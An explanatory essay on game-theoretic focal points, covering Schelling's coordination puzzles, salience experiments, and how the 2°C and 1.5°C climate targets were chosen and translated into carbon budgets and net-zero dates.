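# Temperature targets, warhead ceilings and AI red lines as focal points for cooperation

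## What a focal point is and how a limit can become one

In game theory, a focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. It has to stand out, and everyone has to know that it stands out to the others too, but it need not be the best or fairest option. The idea comes from mid-twentieth-century work on bargaining and limited war.

Several limits that governments have adopted, or that campaigners want them to adopt, look like focal points. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and asks countries to try for 1.5°C. New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and that expired in February 2026, set a ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for each side. Campaigners have called for red lines on AI, meaning limits that nobody may ever cross, such as a ban on letting an AI system launch nuclear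 weapons.

Nobody can derive a limit of 2.0°C rather than 1.9°C from physics, or 1,550 warheads rather than 1,400 from deterrence theory. Why would a number or a ban of this kind make rivals act together, and when does it fail to?

### Coordinating without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a puzzle he gave to a few dozen people. You are to meet someone in New York City. You haven't been told where, you have no prior agreement with the other person, and the two of you cannot communicate. The other person faces the same problem. Where do you go, and at what time?

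More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called his sample unscientific and noted that the station may have been popular because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. This fits his theory, in which what stands out depends on who is choosing.

This table shows the puzzle with only two possible meeting places. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

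| | B goes to the station | B goes to the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes to the station | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to the library | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing its own choice alone. Both of the matching cells are equilibria, which makes this a coordination game: there are several stable outcomes, and each player wants to match the other. (There is a third equilibrium in which both toss a coin and meet half the time.)

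A cannot work out from the payoffs which matching cell to aim for. Suppose A thinks B will go to the station with probability p. Then going to the station is worth p to A and going to the library is worth 1 − p, so A should go to the station if p is above one half. But p depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on. Nothing in the table stops the regress. Swapping the two place names leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for the station is an equally good argument for the library.

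People get out of the regress by using facts that the table leaves out. Schelling's examples include precedent, analogy, symmetry and accidental arrangement. The quality that makes one option stand out is called salience, and he thought uniqueness was an essential part of it. In one of his experiments, people had to find each other on a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

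Everyone must also know that the option stands out, know that the others know it, and so on, which makes it common knowledge. A landmark that means a lot only to A is useless as a meeting place.

### What a focal point cannot do

Many situations where people want limits have a different structure. For example, two rivals might both be better off if both observed a limit on some weapon, but each would like to be the only one to exceed it.

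| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the limit | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so each side does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, and the only equilibrium is for both to break it and get 1 each.

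Salience doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a focal point selects among outcomes that are already stable, and mutual restraint isn't one of them. In the meeting game, once A is sure that B is going to the station, A does best by going there too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by cheating even when A is sure that B will keep the limit.

Repeating the game can make keeping the limit an equilibrium. Suppose the two sides play every year, and each keeps the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it every year after that. Let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that each gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the limit forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which is 3/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 1 in every later year, which is 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when d is at least 1/3.

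Above that value, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. So is mutual breach, because nobody gains from being the only one to hold back. If the limit could be set at several levels, restraint at many of them may also be stable. The rivals then face a coordination game again, in which they have to settle which limit they are keeping and what counts as breaking it. A focal point can settle both. Each side still has an incentive to cheat, which the prospect of retaliation keeps in check, but retaliation requires the other side to notice the breach.

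*Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes emission cuts as a free-rider problem, where each country hopes that others will carry the cost. It also reviews laboratory games that model climate policy with a known threshold for disaster. In these games, "everyone pays nothing" and "everyone pays an equal share" are both equilibria.

### Laboratory evidence on salience

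The cleanest test of Schelling's idea is to ask some people simply to pick an answer, ask others to match a partner, and compare. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, did this with questions such as "name any flower". One group could respond in any way they wished. The other group learned that each of them had a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in the room, and that the objective was to give the same answer as the partner. The linguist Bart Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces these results:

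| Question | Top answers when picking | Top answers when coordinating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 and 2000 6.8% each | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% |

The effect is largest for the year question. Based on these percentages, two randomly chosen pickers had a few percent chance of writing the same year, compared with about 40% for two coordinators.

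People could have matched each other on flowers just by guessing the most popular answer, but that doesn't fully explain their choice of numbers. The pickers' favourite was 7, so coordinators who were merely predicting what others like would have written 7. They chose 1 instead, presumably because they were looking for a rule that singles out one answer, and "the first one" is such a rule. The leading colour also changed, with blue ahead among the pickers and red far ahead among the coordinators. A focal point can therefore be something that few people would have chosen for its own sake.

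Whether this counts as rational is disputed. Geurts reports a 1989 objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued that I have no reason to choose an option because it stands out unless I already have reason to think you will choose it. You are in the same position, so the regress never ends. Geurts answers that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because real people stop reasoning after a few steps and it is rational for each of them to take that into account. If he is right, the power of a focal point depends on how people think, and experiments are the way to find out how far it extends.

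A focal point's pull seems to weaken a good deal when the parties want different things. In Schelling's plain version of heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people drawn at random from his sample would match about 75% of the time. In another version, A got $3 and B got $2 if both chose heads, while A got $2 and B got $3 if both chose tails. There, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads, which gives a match about 58% of the time. Schelling emphasised that this beat chance, and that the disadvantaged side often gave way. But almost all of the gain went to the A's. Averaged over all possible pairings, they would earn about $1.66 and the B's about $1.25, which is what both would expect from tossing coins.

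Alphabetical order, a stronger convention, held up better. Three players, called A, B and C, each had to write those letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the player whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Fourteen of the sixteen C players wrote ABC, even though that order gave them the smallest prize. Based on Schelling's figures, three such players would all write ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three random lists would match less than 3% of the time.

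These were small, informal samples. A more systematic study by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In one game, whose instructions are in the study's *Web Appendix*, subjects imagined being randomly paired with a University of Chicago student and chose between Chicago skyscrapers. Salient labels often helped players coordinate when their payoffs were equal, but the labels lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed even slightly, and players often failed to match.

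The study suggests that a trivial difference in prizes matters so much because people reason only a few steps deep, which economists call level-k thinking. When the prizes are equal, the label is the players' only clue. Unequal prizes add a second clue, which points the two players in opposite directions. If each chooses the option that gives them the larger prize, they fail to coordinate. They also fail if each expects the other to do that and gives way.

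Imagined prizes are weak evidence by themselves, since people might concentrate harder when more is at stake. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the stakes. Larger stakes improved coordination on the salient option when payoffs were symmetric. When payoffs were asymmetric, larger stakes made no difference, and players matched about as often as predicted by both level-k thinking and an equilibrium in which both players randomise. In that equilibrium of Schelling's $3 and $2 game, A chooses heads with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, so they match 48% of the time, slightly less than the 50% they would get by each flipping a coin.

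This is a problem for real limits, which nearly always burden some parties more than others. But the experiments did not let players talk to each other, which is an important omission.

### Limits that people negotiate

Schelling argued that focal points still matter when people can talk to each other, and his argument is the main reason to apply the idea to treaties. Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that both sides would accept rather than have no deal. Anywhere in that range, each side could hold out for more, and each knows that the other would probably concede. To reach agreement, they need a point from which neither expects the other to retreat.

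Points that differ from their neighbours only by degree make poor focal points. In Schelling's example, someone who has demanded 60% can come down to 50% and hold firm there, but if he comes down to 49%, the other side will assume that he is going to keep conceding. A focal point can be defended by asking, in Schelling's phrase, "If not here, where?", but that defence doesn't work at 49%.

Schelling gave examples from negotiations. After long discussion of complicated formulas, contributions to the United Nations' relief agency of the 1940s were set at a flat 1% of gross national product. Several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on 50–50 within a few years of the Second World War. Zero stands out in the same way, which is why "no gas" was an easier rule for armies to share than any limit on the amount. He admitted in a footnote that the United States also wanted the 1%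 formula. So salience and power can be hard to tell apart, and a strong party may get its way partly by proposing something simple.

So people can also create a focal point or spoil one. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without communicating. Most people split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people fell back on an equal split. The extra facts were arguably relevant to a fair division, but they made the proportional split less obvious. Schelling concluded that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can keep adding definitions and considerations until no outcome is obvious.

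An outside suggestion can create a focal point. In a dispute over the reward for finding $16, the owner offered $2 and the finder demanded half. A mediator proposed $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and the two then had to write down their claims separately. All fifteen respondents followed the proposal. It had no authority behind it, but it was the only one that came from neither party.

### Agreed limits and danger points

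An agreed limit is a line that parties adopt by convention, whether or not harm rises sharply there. A danger point is the level at which harm does rise sharply, and nobody may know where it is. People often defend an agreed limit as if it were a danger point.

Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, use the 50 km/h speed limit in many European cities to explain the difference. The limit is 50 rather than 47 or 53 because 50 is a focal point. A limit of 10 would make driving pointless and a limit of 100 would make it too dangerous, but traffic science doesn't determine a single number between them. It doesn't have to, because a city can choose a limit, apply it to everybody, and change it later if experience suggests a better one. Scientists can still contribute a lot, such as accident statistics for different limits.

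Jaeger and Jaeger think 2°C is best understood as a focal point, rather than as the edge of a catastrophe or the result of a cost-benefit calculation. They conclude that the likelihood that the world will overshoot 2°C is no more an argument against the number than the possibility of speeding is an argument against speed limits.

The comparison with a speed limit helps explain why a limit can be arbitrary and still useful, but it explains less well why people would obey one. A driver has a speedometer and a brake, and police enforce the limit, whereas no single government controls global temperature. Jaeger and Jaeger concede part of this when they say that the 2°C target does not prescribe individual actions the way a speed limit does.

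If all parties knew where a real danger point was, they could rely less on convention, because the point would stand out on its own and crossing it would itself cause harm. An agreed limit has neither advantage, so it depends on the parties continuing to expect each other to treat it as the limit.

### Five questions to ask of any limit

The theory and experiments suggest five questions that apply equally to a temperature target, a warhead ceiling and a ban on some use of AI.

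1. Does it stand out? Round numbers, equal shares, zero and whatever is already in use have an advantage. A limit with many conditions attached is more like Schelling's tax puzzle after he had added the family details.

2. Can all sides see whether someone has crossed it? In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint is stable only because a breach brings retaliation, and nobody retaliates against a breach that they haven't noticed.

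3. Does each party know from it what to do? Everyone can agree on a destination without agreeing on who walks how far. A speed limit passes this test easily, and a global temperature doesn't.

4. Can each party accept it? Acceptance doesn't require equal benefits, as the players who wrote ABC in third place showed. But unequal payoffs are where coordination broke down in the laboratory, and raising the stakes did not repair it.

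5. Does it survive a breach? A speed limit outlasts any number of speeding drivers. Schelling expected the opposite of an army that retreats past a river: once it has given up the obvious line, neither side has a reason to expect it to stop at the next one.

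## How 2°C and 1.5°C were chosen

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change commits its members to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system", but it gives no figure for how much warming is dangerous. Governments eventually settled on 2°C, a figure that predated the convention and began as a passing remark.

### From a rough guess to a European position

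In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus was modelling how the energy industry could keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below a given limit. He knew of nobody who had proposed a limit, so as a first approximation he suggested keeping the climate within its natural range. He wrote that global temperature had varied by about 5°C either way between climates, that it was already near the top of that range, and that another 2 or 3°C would take it beyond anything in the last several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus repeated the passage in 1977 and added a graph, which Jaeger and Jaeger identify as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit.

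Nordhaus's suggestion still differed from the modern limit because he gave two numbers and measured from the temperature of his own day rather than from pre-industrial times. The limit he favoured for his model was a doubling of carbon dioxide, which studies of the time expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4°C of warming. He also tried limits of 50% and 200% above the original concentration. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and his figures rough guesses, and he wasn't certain he had judged even the desired direction of change correctly. In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten about the suggestion.

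The 2°C figure reappeared in 1990 with a different justification. *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, edited by Rijsberman and Swart (1990), presented the work of an international advisory group that was a forerunner of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Participants at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam agreed on the targets. They described 2°C as an upper limit, beyond which they expected the risk of grave damage to rise rapidly. *Two degrees* (Hope and Pearce, 2014) points out that the same report also warned that anything above 1°C might bring "rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses". A "traffic light" scheme published the following year kept both numbers, with amber starting at about 1°C and red at about 2°C, but politicians took up only the 2°C figure.

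The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the German government, then calculated a limit in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the convention's first conference. The council first decided how much climate change people and nature could tolerate, then worked out which emissions would keep the world within that range. The tolerable range ran from the average temperature of the last ice age, 10.4°C, to that of the last warm period before it, 16.1°C. The council widened this by 0.5°C at each end, which gave a maximum of 16.6°C. The global average in 1995 was 15.3°C, 1.3°C below that maximum. The world had already warmed by about 0.7°C since pre-industrial times, so the limit on total warming came to 2.0°C.

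Without the extra half degree, the same calculation gives 1.5°C. The council said it had deliberately set wide boundaries to avoid exaggerating what climate policy had to achieve. So 2°C was a generous estimate of how much warming the world could tolerate, although many people later took it for the limit of safe warming.

WBGU, which called the exercise a thought experiment, also set a limit on the speed of warming. It estimated that warming of 0.2°C per decade would cost about 5% of gross world product in damage and adaptation, which it considered the most society could bear. It reduced the permitted speed to zero as the temperature approached 16.6°C. A single temperature was easier to remember and repeat. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) remarks that limits on the long-term rate of warming never got much attention, "maybe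 unjustifiably so".

In 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Angela Merkel of Germany, declared that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level. Jaeger and Jaeger credit Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, whose reasoning was the basis for the council's temperature range, with persuading Merkel.

The European Commission's *Winning the Battle Against Global Climate Change* (2005) said that the ministers had acted on the basis of the IPCC's second assessment report. This overstated the scientific backing for the 2°C target. Jaeger and Jaeger found that no IPCC document up to 2010 had discussed the target, and Knutti and colleagues say that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target.

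### How the number became global

For years 2°C was mainly a European position. According to Hope and Pearce, US diplomats reportedly removed it in 2008 from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed for the summit of the G8, a group of large industrialised countries. The G8 accepted it at L'Aquila in Italy in July 2009. A day later the Major Economies Forum, which also includes China, India and Brazil, accepted it for the first time, DW's *Big climate deal* (2009) reported. Both groups said they recognised a "scientific view" that warming should not exceed 2°C.

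Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, welcomed the G8 leaders' endorsement of 2°C as a big step but complained that they had accepted only half of the science. According to UN News' *G8 leaders ‘ignored’ UN’s scientific findings on climate change, says official* (2009), he said that anyone who accepted 2°C should also have accepted that emissions had to peak by 2015. His complaint shows that 2°C was easy to endorse because it didn't require any particular government to do anything.

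The UN conference in Copenhagen that December produced the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* but no binding cuts. The accord again cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, but the conference only took note of it without adopting it. Governments formally adopted the 2°C goal at Cancún in 2010, though Knutti and colleagues date the formal decision to a conference two years later.

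By then every government knew that the others had publicly named the same number, the kind of common knowledge a focal point needs. But they had arrived at it partly through a misunderstanding. Jaeger and Jaeger observe that policymakers treated 2°C as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political issue.

### Three views of the number

Jaeger and Jaeger sort the arguments for 2°C into three views. One is the catastrophe view, that 2°C is a danger point. Supporters of this view can cite the record of past climates, as well as studies that found a steep rise in water shortages or extinctions at around 2°C.

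The appropriate limit depends on which danger it is meant to avoid. Simulations that Jaeger and Jaeger cite suggested that the world could avoid one much-discussed risk, a breakdown of the Atlantic currents that warm parts of Europe, by keeping warming below 2.5°C. Experts' estimates of the probability of a breakdown this century ranged from 0 to 80%. A study of water shortages seemed to support a limit of 1.5°C. The climate scientist James Hansen, who was worried about sea levels over the coming centuries, argued for reducing carbon dioxide below the level already in the atmosphere.

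Knutti and colleagues also find clear thresholds in some local systems but little evidence of a single global one. Harm can rise steeply without a threshold. By their figures, very hot days increase about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. That is a strong reason to prefer less warming, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 2°C in particular.

The cost-benefit approach sets the limit at the point where making it slightly stricter would cost as much as the damage it prevented. It has the merit of considering other causes of suffering, such as poverty that an expensive climate policy might prolong, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. Nordhaus later replaced his early guess with this kind of analysis, and in 2008 he calculated an optimum of about 3.5°C.

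The European Commission argued in 2005 that the benefits of 2°C outweighed the costs, but Jaeger and Jaeger show that the figures it quoted support a much stricter limit. By those figures, tightening the limit from 2.5°C to 2°C would save about 0.5% of world output in 2100 and cost about 0.07%. With benefits about seven times the costs, it would make sense to tighten the limit further, to 1°C or even 0.5°C. They also drew curves, consistent with the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, for which 2°C looks about right, but found it difficult to say why anyone should prefer those curves to Nordhaus's.

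On the focal point view, which they favour, 2°C need not be the best number. They think it stands out because people find temperature more intuitive than parts per million of a gas, and because of the story that it marks the warmest climate humans have ever known. They admit that 3°C, or 2° Fahrenheit, might have worked as well.

Jaeger and Jaeger's view is weakest where cutting emissions resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because a country can then gain by leaving expensive cuts to others. They accept that no major economy will seriously cut emissions if it expects the cuts to disrupt its economy. But they argue that at least some countries can cut successfully even if their competitors don't, and that these pioneers can show the others that it pays. If Jaeger and Jaeger are right, the shift to clean energy is closer to a coordination game. Whether they are right depends on technology and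 economics, not on the salience of the number 2.

The focal point view is also hard to test, because whichever number had been chosen would look obvious in hindsight. But Jaeger and Jaeger made one comparison that later events could contradict, writing that 2 is "a much better focal point than, say, 1.5".

### The campaign for 1.5°C

Small island states were already campaigning for 1.5°C. At Copenhagen, many Caribbean governments said that 2°C was unacceptable and that even 1.5°C would threaten the survival of their communities. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, objected that the G8 was trying to present 2°C as a consensus when many developing countries disagreed.

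More than 100 countries, over two-thirds of the convention's members, came to support 1.5°C. The supporters of 2°C were mainly rich countries and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil, and they included most of the big emitters.

The two sides had different things at stake. Knutti and colleagues note that when the global average rises by 2°C, some land areas warm by as much as 5°C, and that a low-lying island can lose its territory to sea-level rise that a rich country could afford to adapt to. A lower limit might also have helped vulnerable countries claim compensation, since the world was more likely to cross it.

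At Cancún, the islands and their allies secured a review of whether 2°C was strict enough. It ran from 2013 to 2015 and included a series of meetings at which delegates questioned scientists. In the first year, environmental groups published *Adequacy and feasibility of the 1.5°C long-term global limit* (Schaeffer, Hare and colleagues, 2013), which argued for the lower limit. The scientists could not say as much as the delegates wanted, because few studies had looked at the effects of 1.5°C. They had better evidence that protecting at least half of coral reefs would require keeping warming below 1.5°C.

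A dispute at the IPCC shows how much governments cared about which numbers stood out. In March 2014 they met in Yokohama to approve a summary that included a chart of climate risks, and the draft chart had dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for another at 1.5°C, with support from several island states and later from France and Germany. Other governments objected that this would amount to prescribing policy. The scientists then offered to draw a line at every half degree, which wouldn't have singled out any temperature, but the governments couldn't agree on that either, and the chart was published without any lines.

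The review's 2015 expert report, as quoted by Knutti and colleagues, rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. It recommended treating 2°C as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and said that less warming would be preferable.

Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015, sets the goal of holding warming to "well below 2°C" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

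Jaeger and Jaeger were partly right, since the treaty used a firmer verb for 2°C than for 1.5°C. But 1.5°C was a good enough focal point for more than 100 governments to unite around, and it was in a treaty within five years of their article. It isn't a whole number, but it is the obvious next step down from 2°C for people already counting in half degrees. Campaigners for 1.7°C would have had to explain why they weren't asking for 1.6°C. A large group of countries also had a strong reason to keep insisting on 1.5°C, which mattered more than its being a slightly less round number.

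### Did two numbers help?

Having two targets makes each harder to defend. Schelling's question "If not here, where?" is hard to answer when there is only one obvious place to stop, but the Paris Agreement provides a second. A government that gives up on 1.5°C can fall back on 2°C and claim to be within the agreement. The phrase "well below 2°C" adds to the problem, since nobody can say for certain whether 1.8°C would qualify.

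Adding 1.5°C made the agreement's stated goal more ambitious. The Cancún goal allowed any warming below 2°C, while under the Paris wording, warming close to 2°C counts as a failure. Including both numbers also made the text acceptable to both camps, which a single number might not have done.

Knutti and colleagues, writing shortly before the Paris conference, thought the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C made little practical difference for the moment, because both targets required very similar immediate decisions. They were more concerned that the world was on a path that could lead to 3–5°C of warming by 2100. If they were right, the second number can't have diverted much effort at first, and the difference would show up later, in how soon emissions have to reach zero. The two numbers probably added ambition and made the agreement easier to accept, but made it less clear what counts as a breach.

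### Does it matter that the limit is arbitrary?

In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the political scientist Roger Pielke argues that the 2°C target no longer follows from the science that originally justified it. He repeats WBGU's calculation with an estimate from the IPCC's 2021 report, which put the last warm period at 0.5–1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Using the bottom of that range, he concludes that under the original method the 2°C target "should actually be a 1C temperature target". The world has already passed 1°C.

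But the result depends on his choosing the bottom of the range. The last two columns of this table extend his calculation to the middle and the top.

| | WBGU, 1995 | Pielke, bottom of range | Middle of range | Top of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-industrial average | 14.6°C | 14.6°C | 14.6°C | 14.6°C |
| Last warm period | 16.1°C | 15.1°C | 15.6°C | 16.1°C |
| Maximum, with 0.5°C margin | 16.6°C | 15.6°C | 16.1°C | 16.6°C |
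| Limit above pre-industrial | 2.0°C | 1.0°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C |

The method can therefore produce 1°C, 1.5°C or 2°C from the same evidence. This supports Pielke's claim that 2°C is arbitrary but undermines his claim that the limit should be 1°C. The 0.5°C margin was also a judgement, and Pielke quotes a 1999 paper in which the method's creators called their numbers provisional.

He would replace the temperature targets with a goal of zero energy from fossil fuels. Knutti and colleagues agree with him that 2°C is a political choice and that people are wrong to think science has shown it to be safe. But they examined alternatives such as greenhouse gas concentrations, sea level and the heat absorbed by the oceans, and concluded that global temperature is the best quantity for a target. Like Jaeger and Jaeger, they compare choosing the number to setting a speed limit.

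As that comparison suggests, the usual reply to people who call the limit arbitrary is that a convention doesn't need an exact derivation. But that doesn't make all numbers equally good. The choice between 1.5°C and 2°C has large consequences for coral reefs and low-lying islands, and calling the limit a convention doesn't settle whose losses should count.

It also doesn't excuse presenting a convention as "the scientific view". Doing so may have helped the number spread, but it also exposed the number to critics like Pielke, who only have to show that it doesn't follow from the science alone.

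A convention also has to be clear, and the 2°C limit is less clear than it looks. The IPCC has used 1750 to represent pre-industrial conditions, but thermometer records of global temperature go back only to about 1850. Knutti and colleagues say a later baseline would make sense scientifically, but governments dispute it because it would change how much past warming each country is responsible for. It's also unclear whether the limit forbids any warming above 2°C or allows a temporary overshoot. Jaeger and Jaeger read it as allowing an overshoot, provided that warming settles at no more than 2°C from around 2100 onwards.

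The effects of a mistaken temperature target are harder to reverse than those of a mistaken speed limit. Jaeger and Jaeger suggest that governments might revise the target after several decades of experience, as a city might revise its speed limit. Knutti and colleagues argue against this kind of thinking, writing that climate change "is not a trial-and-error experiment" because most of the warming would persist for centuries even if emissions stopped. If 2°C proves too high, governments can change the target, but to undo the warming they would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. This is a good reason to choose a number towards the lower end of the plausible range.

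## What the temperature goals changed, and what they did not

It takes several steps to get from a limit of 2°C to government decisions on matters like power-station permits and fuel taxes. Scientists and officials convert the temperature into a quantity of carbon dioxide, the quantity into a date by which emissions must reach zero, and the date into targets for countries, industries and companies. Physics determines most of the early steps, but the later ones depend on who accepts the larger share of the work, which the temperature goals did not specify.

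### From a temperature to a quantity of carbon

Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, because two effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also become less able to absorb carbon and heat. The median estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO2. A tonne causes about the same warming whichever country emits it and in whichever decade.

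For any temperature limit, then, there is a remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before reaching it. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculates the budget for 1.5°C as follows:

1. Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24°C over the decade 2016–2025.
2. Future changes in methane, air pollution and other things besides CO2 will add about 0.10°C.
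3. That leaves 1.50 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C for CO2.
4. At 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt, this is about 360 Gt, counted from the middle of the decade.
5. People emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 Gt.

The remainder is about 140 Gt. Forster's published figure is 130 Gt, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the inputs. Either amount would last a little over three years at the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year.

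A budget of 130 Gt gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The budgets in this table are Forster's, and the last two columns are calculated from them. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, a budget lasts twice as long as it would if they stayed constant.

| Limit | Chance of staying below it | Budget from start of 2026 | Years at 42 Gt a year | Zero emissions on a straight line |
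| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5°C | 50% | 130 Gt | 3.1 | about 2032 |
| 1.5°C | 67% | 80 Gt | 1.9 | about 2030 |
| 1.5°C | 83% | 30 Gt | 0.7 | about 2027 |
| 1.7°C | 50% | 500 Gt | 11.9 | about 2050 |
| 1.7°C | 67% | 390 Gt | 9.3 | about 2045 |
| 1.7°C | 83% | 300 Gt | 7.1 | about 2040 |
| 2.0°C | 50% | 1,050 Gt | 25.0 | about 2076 |
| 2.0°C | 67% | 860 Gt | 20.5 | about 2067 |
| 2.0°C | 83% | 690 Gt | 16.4 | about 2059 |

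The probability of staying below a temperature limit is in effect a second target, which the Paris Agreement doesn't specify. Accepting an even chance of staying below 2°C, rather than a two-in-three chance, allows another 190 Gt of CO2, or four and a half years of the world's emissions, without changing the 2°C target.

The percentages also understate the uncertainty, because they cover only how strongly temperature responds to CO2. Forster estimates that success or failure in cutting emissions other than CO2 could raise or lower the budgets by around 200 Gt, which is more than the whole budget for a 50% chance of staying within 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published that November, put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 Gt, which is higher than Forster's figure even though it came after most of another year's emissions.

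The budget also changes as the science does. Forster's estimate for the start of 2026 is about 370 Gt smaller than the one the IPCC gave for 2020. Emissions between those dates account for about 250 Gt of the difference. Most of the rest comes from better models of the particles in polluted air, which cool the planet and will become scarcer as countries cut pollution.

### From a quantity to somebody's job

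Warming from CO2 more or less stops when emissions do, so any temperature limit requires the world to reach net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they put in. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement calls for a similar balance for all greenhouse gases in the second half of the century. Zero is an excellent focal point, and a single country can aim for it, which it can't do with a temperature.

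A global date still doesn't determine how much each country may emit before then. Suppose governments divided up the 500 Gt that gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C. If they allocated it by current share of fossil emissions, China (32%) would get about 160 Gt and India (about 8%) about 40 Gt. If they allocated it equally per person, China would get about 85 Gt and India about 90 Gt. Both rules are simple enough to be focal points, but they favour different countries. This resembles the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, in which players often failed to match when they preferred different outcomes. A third rule, which counts past emissions, could leave some countries that industrialised early with a negative share.

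Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no one is required to make the pledges add up to the temperature goal.

Other organisations have turned the temperature goals into targets for industries and companies. In 2021 the International Energy Agency, which advises mainly rich governments, published a route to net zero by 2050 that involved no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved and no sales of new petrol or diesel cars after 2035. The Science Based Targets initiative, founded in 2015, checks companies' targets against the temperature goals. Its simplest method for 1.5°C requires a company to cut its emissions every year by 4.2% of their starting level. Because the percentage is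 the same for every company, the method divides the emissions budget in proportion to current emissions. Countries had been unable to agree on how to divide the budget among themselves.

### What people built around the numbers

At the Paris conference, governments asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C, which it published in October 2018. In scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C, CO2 emissions typically fell by about 45% from 2010 to 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. In scenarios for 2°C, they typically fell by about 25% over the same period and reached net zero around 2070. The report also made the case for 1.5°C much stronger than it had been when delegates were reviewing the 2°C goal. It projected that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C.

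The benchmarks for 2030 and 2050 spread quickly, but some retellings again mistook an agreed limit for the point where danger begins, this time with a date. Newspapers reported that the world had 12 years left to prevent a catastrophe. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, publicly asked protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030, because the IPCC had not said that.

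Net-zero targets are the clearest case of governments acting on the 1.5°C goal. A week after the IPCC's 2018 report, the British government asked its climate advisers whether its target of an 80% cut by 2050 was still adequate, and in June 2019 it raised the target to 100%. The European Union put net zero by 2050 into law in 2021. China announced 2060 in 2020, and India later announced 2070. By the end of 2021, governments responsible for more than four-fifths of global emissions had announced a net-zero date, though many had not made it law. Many governments chose 2050, the IPCC's figure for the world as a whole, and most of the others chose another round number. The dates would be scattered if each country had calculated its own from its wealth and energy system.

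Protesters used the numbers too. Caribbean campaigners' slogan at Copenhagen was "1.5 to stay alive". A decade later Greta Thunberg, the Swedish teenager whose school strikes had become a worldwide movement, told a UN summit that halving emissions in ten years would give only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. She then gave the carbon budget for a 67% chance, treating the probability of staying below 1.5°C as a second target.

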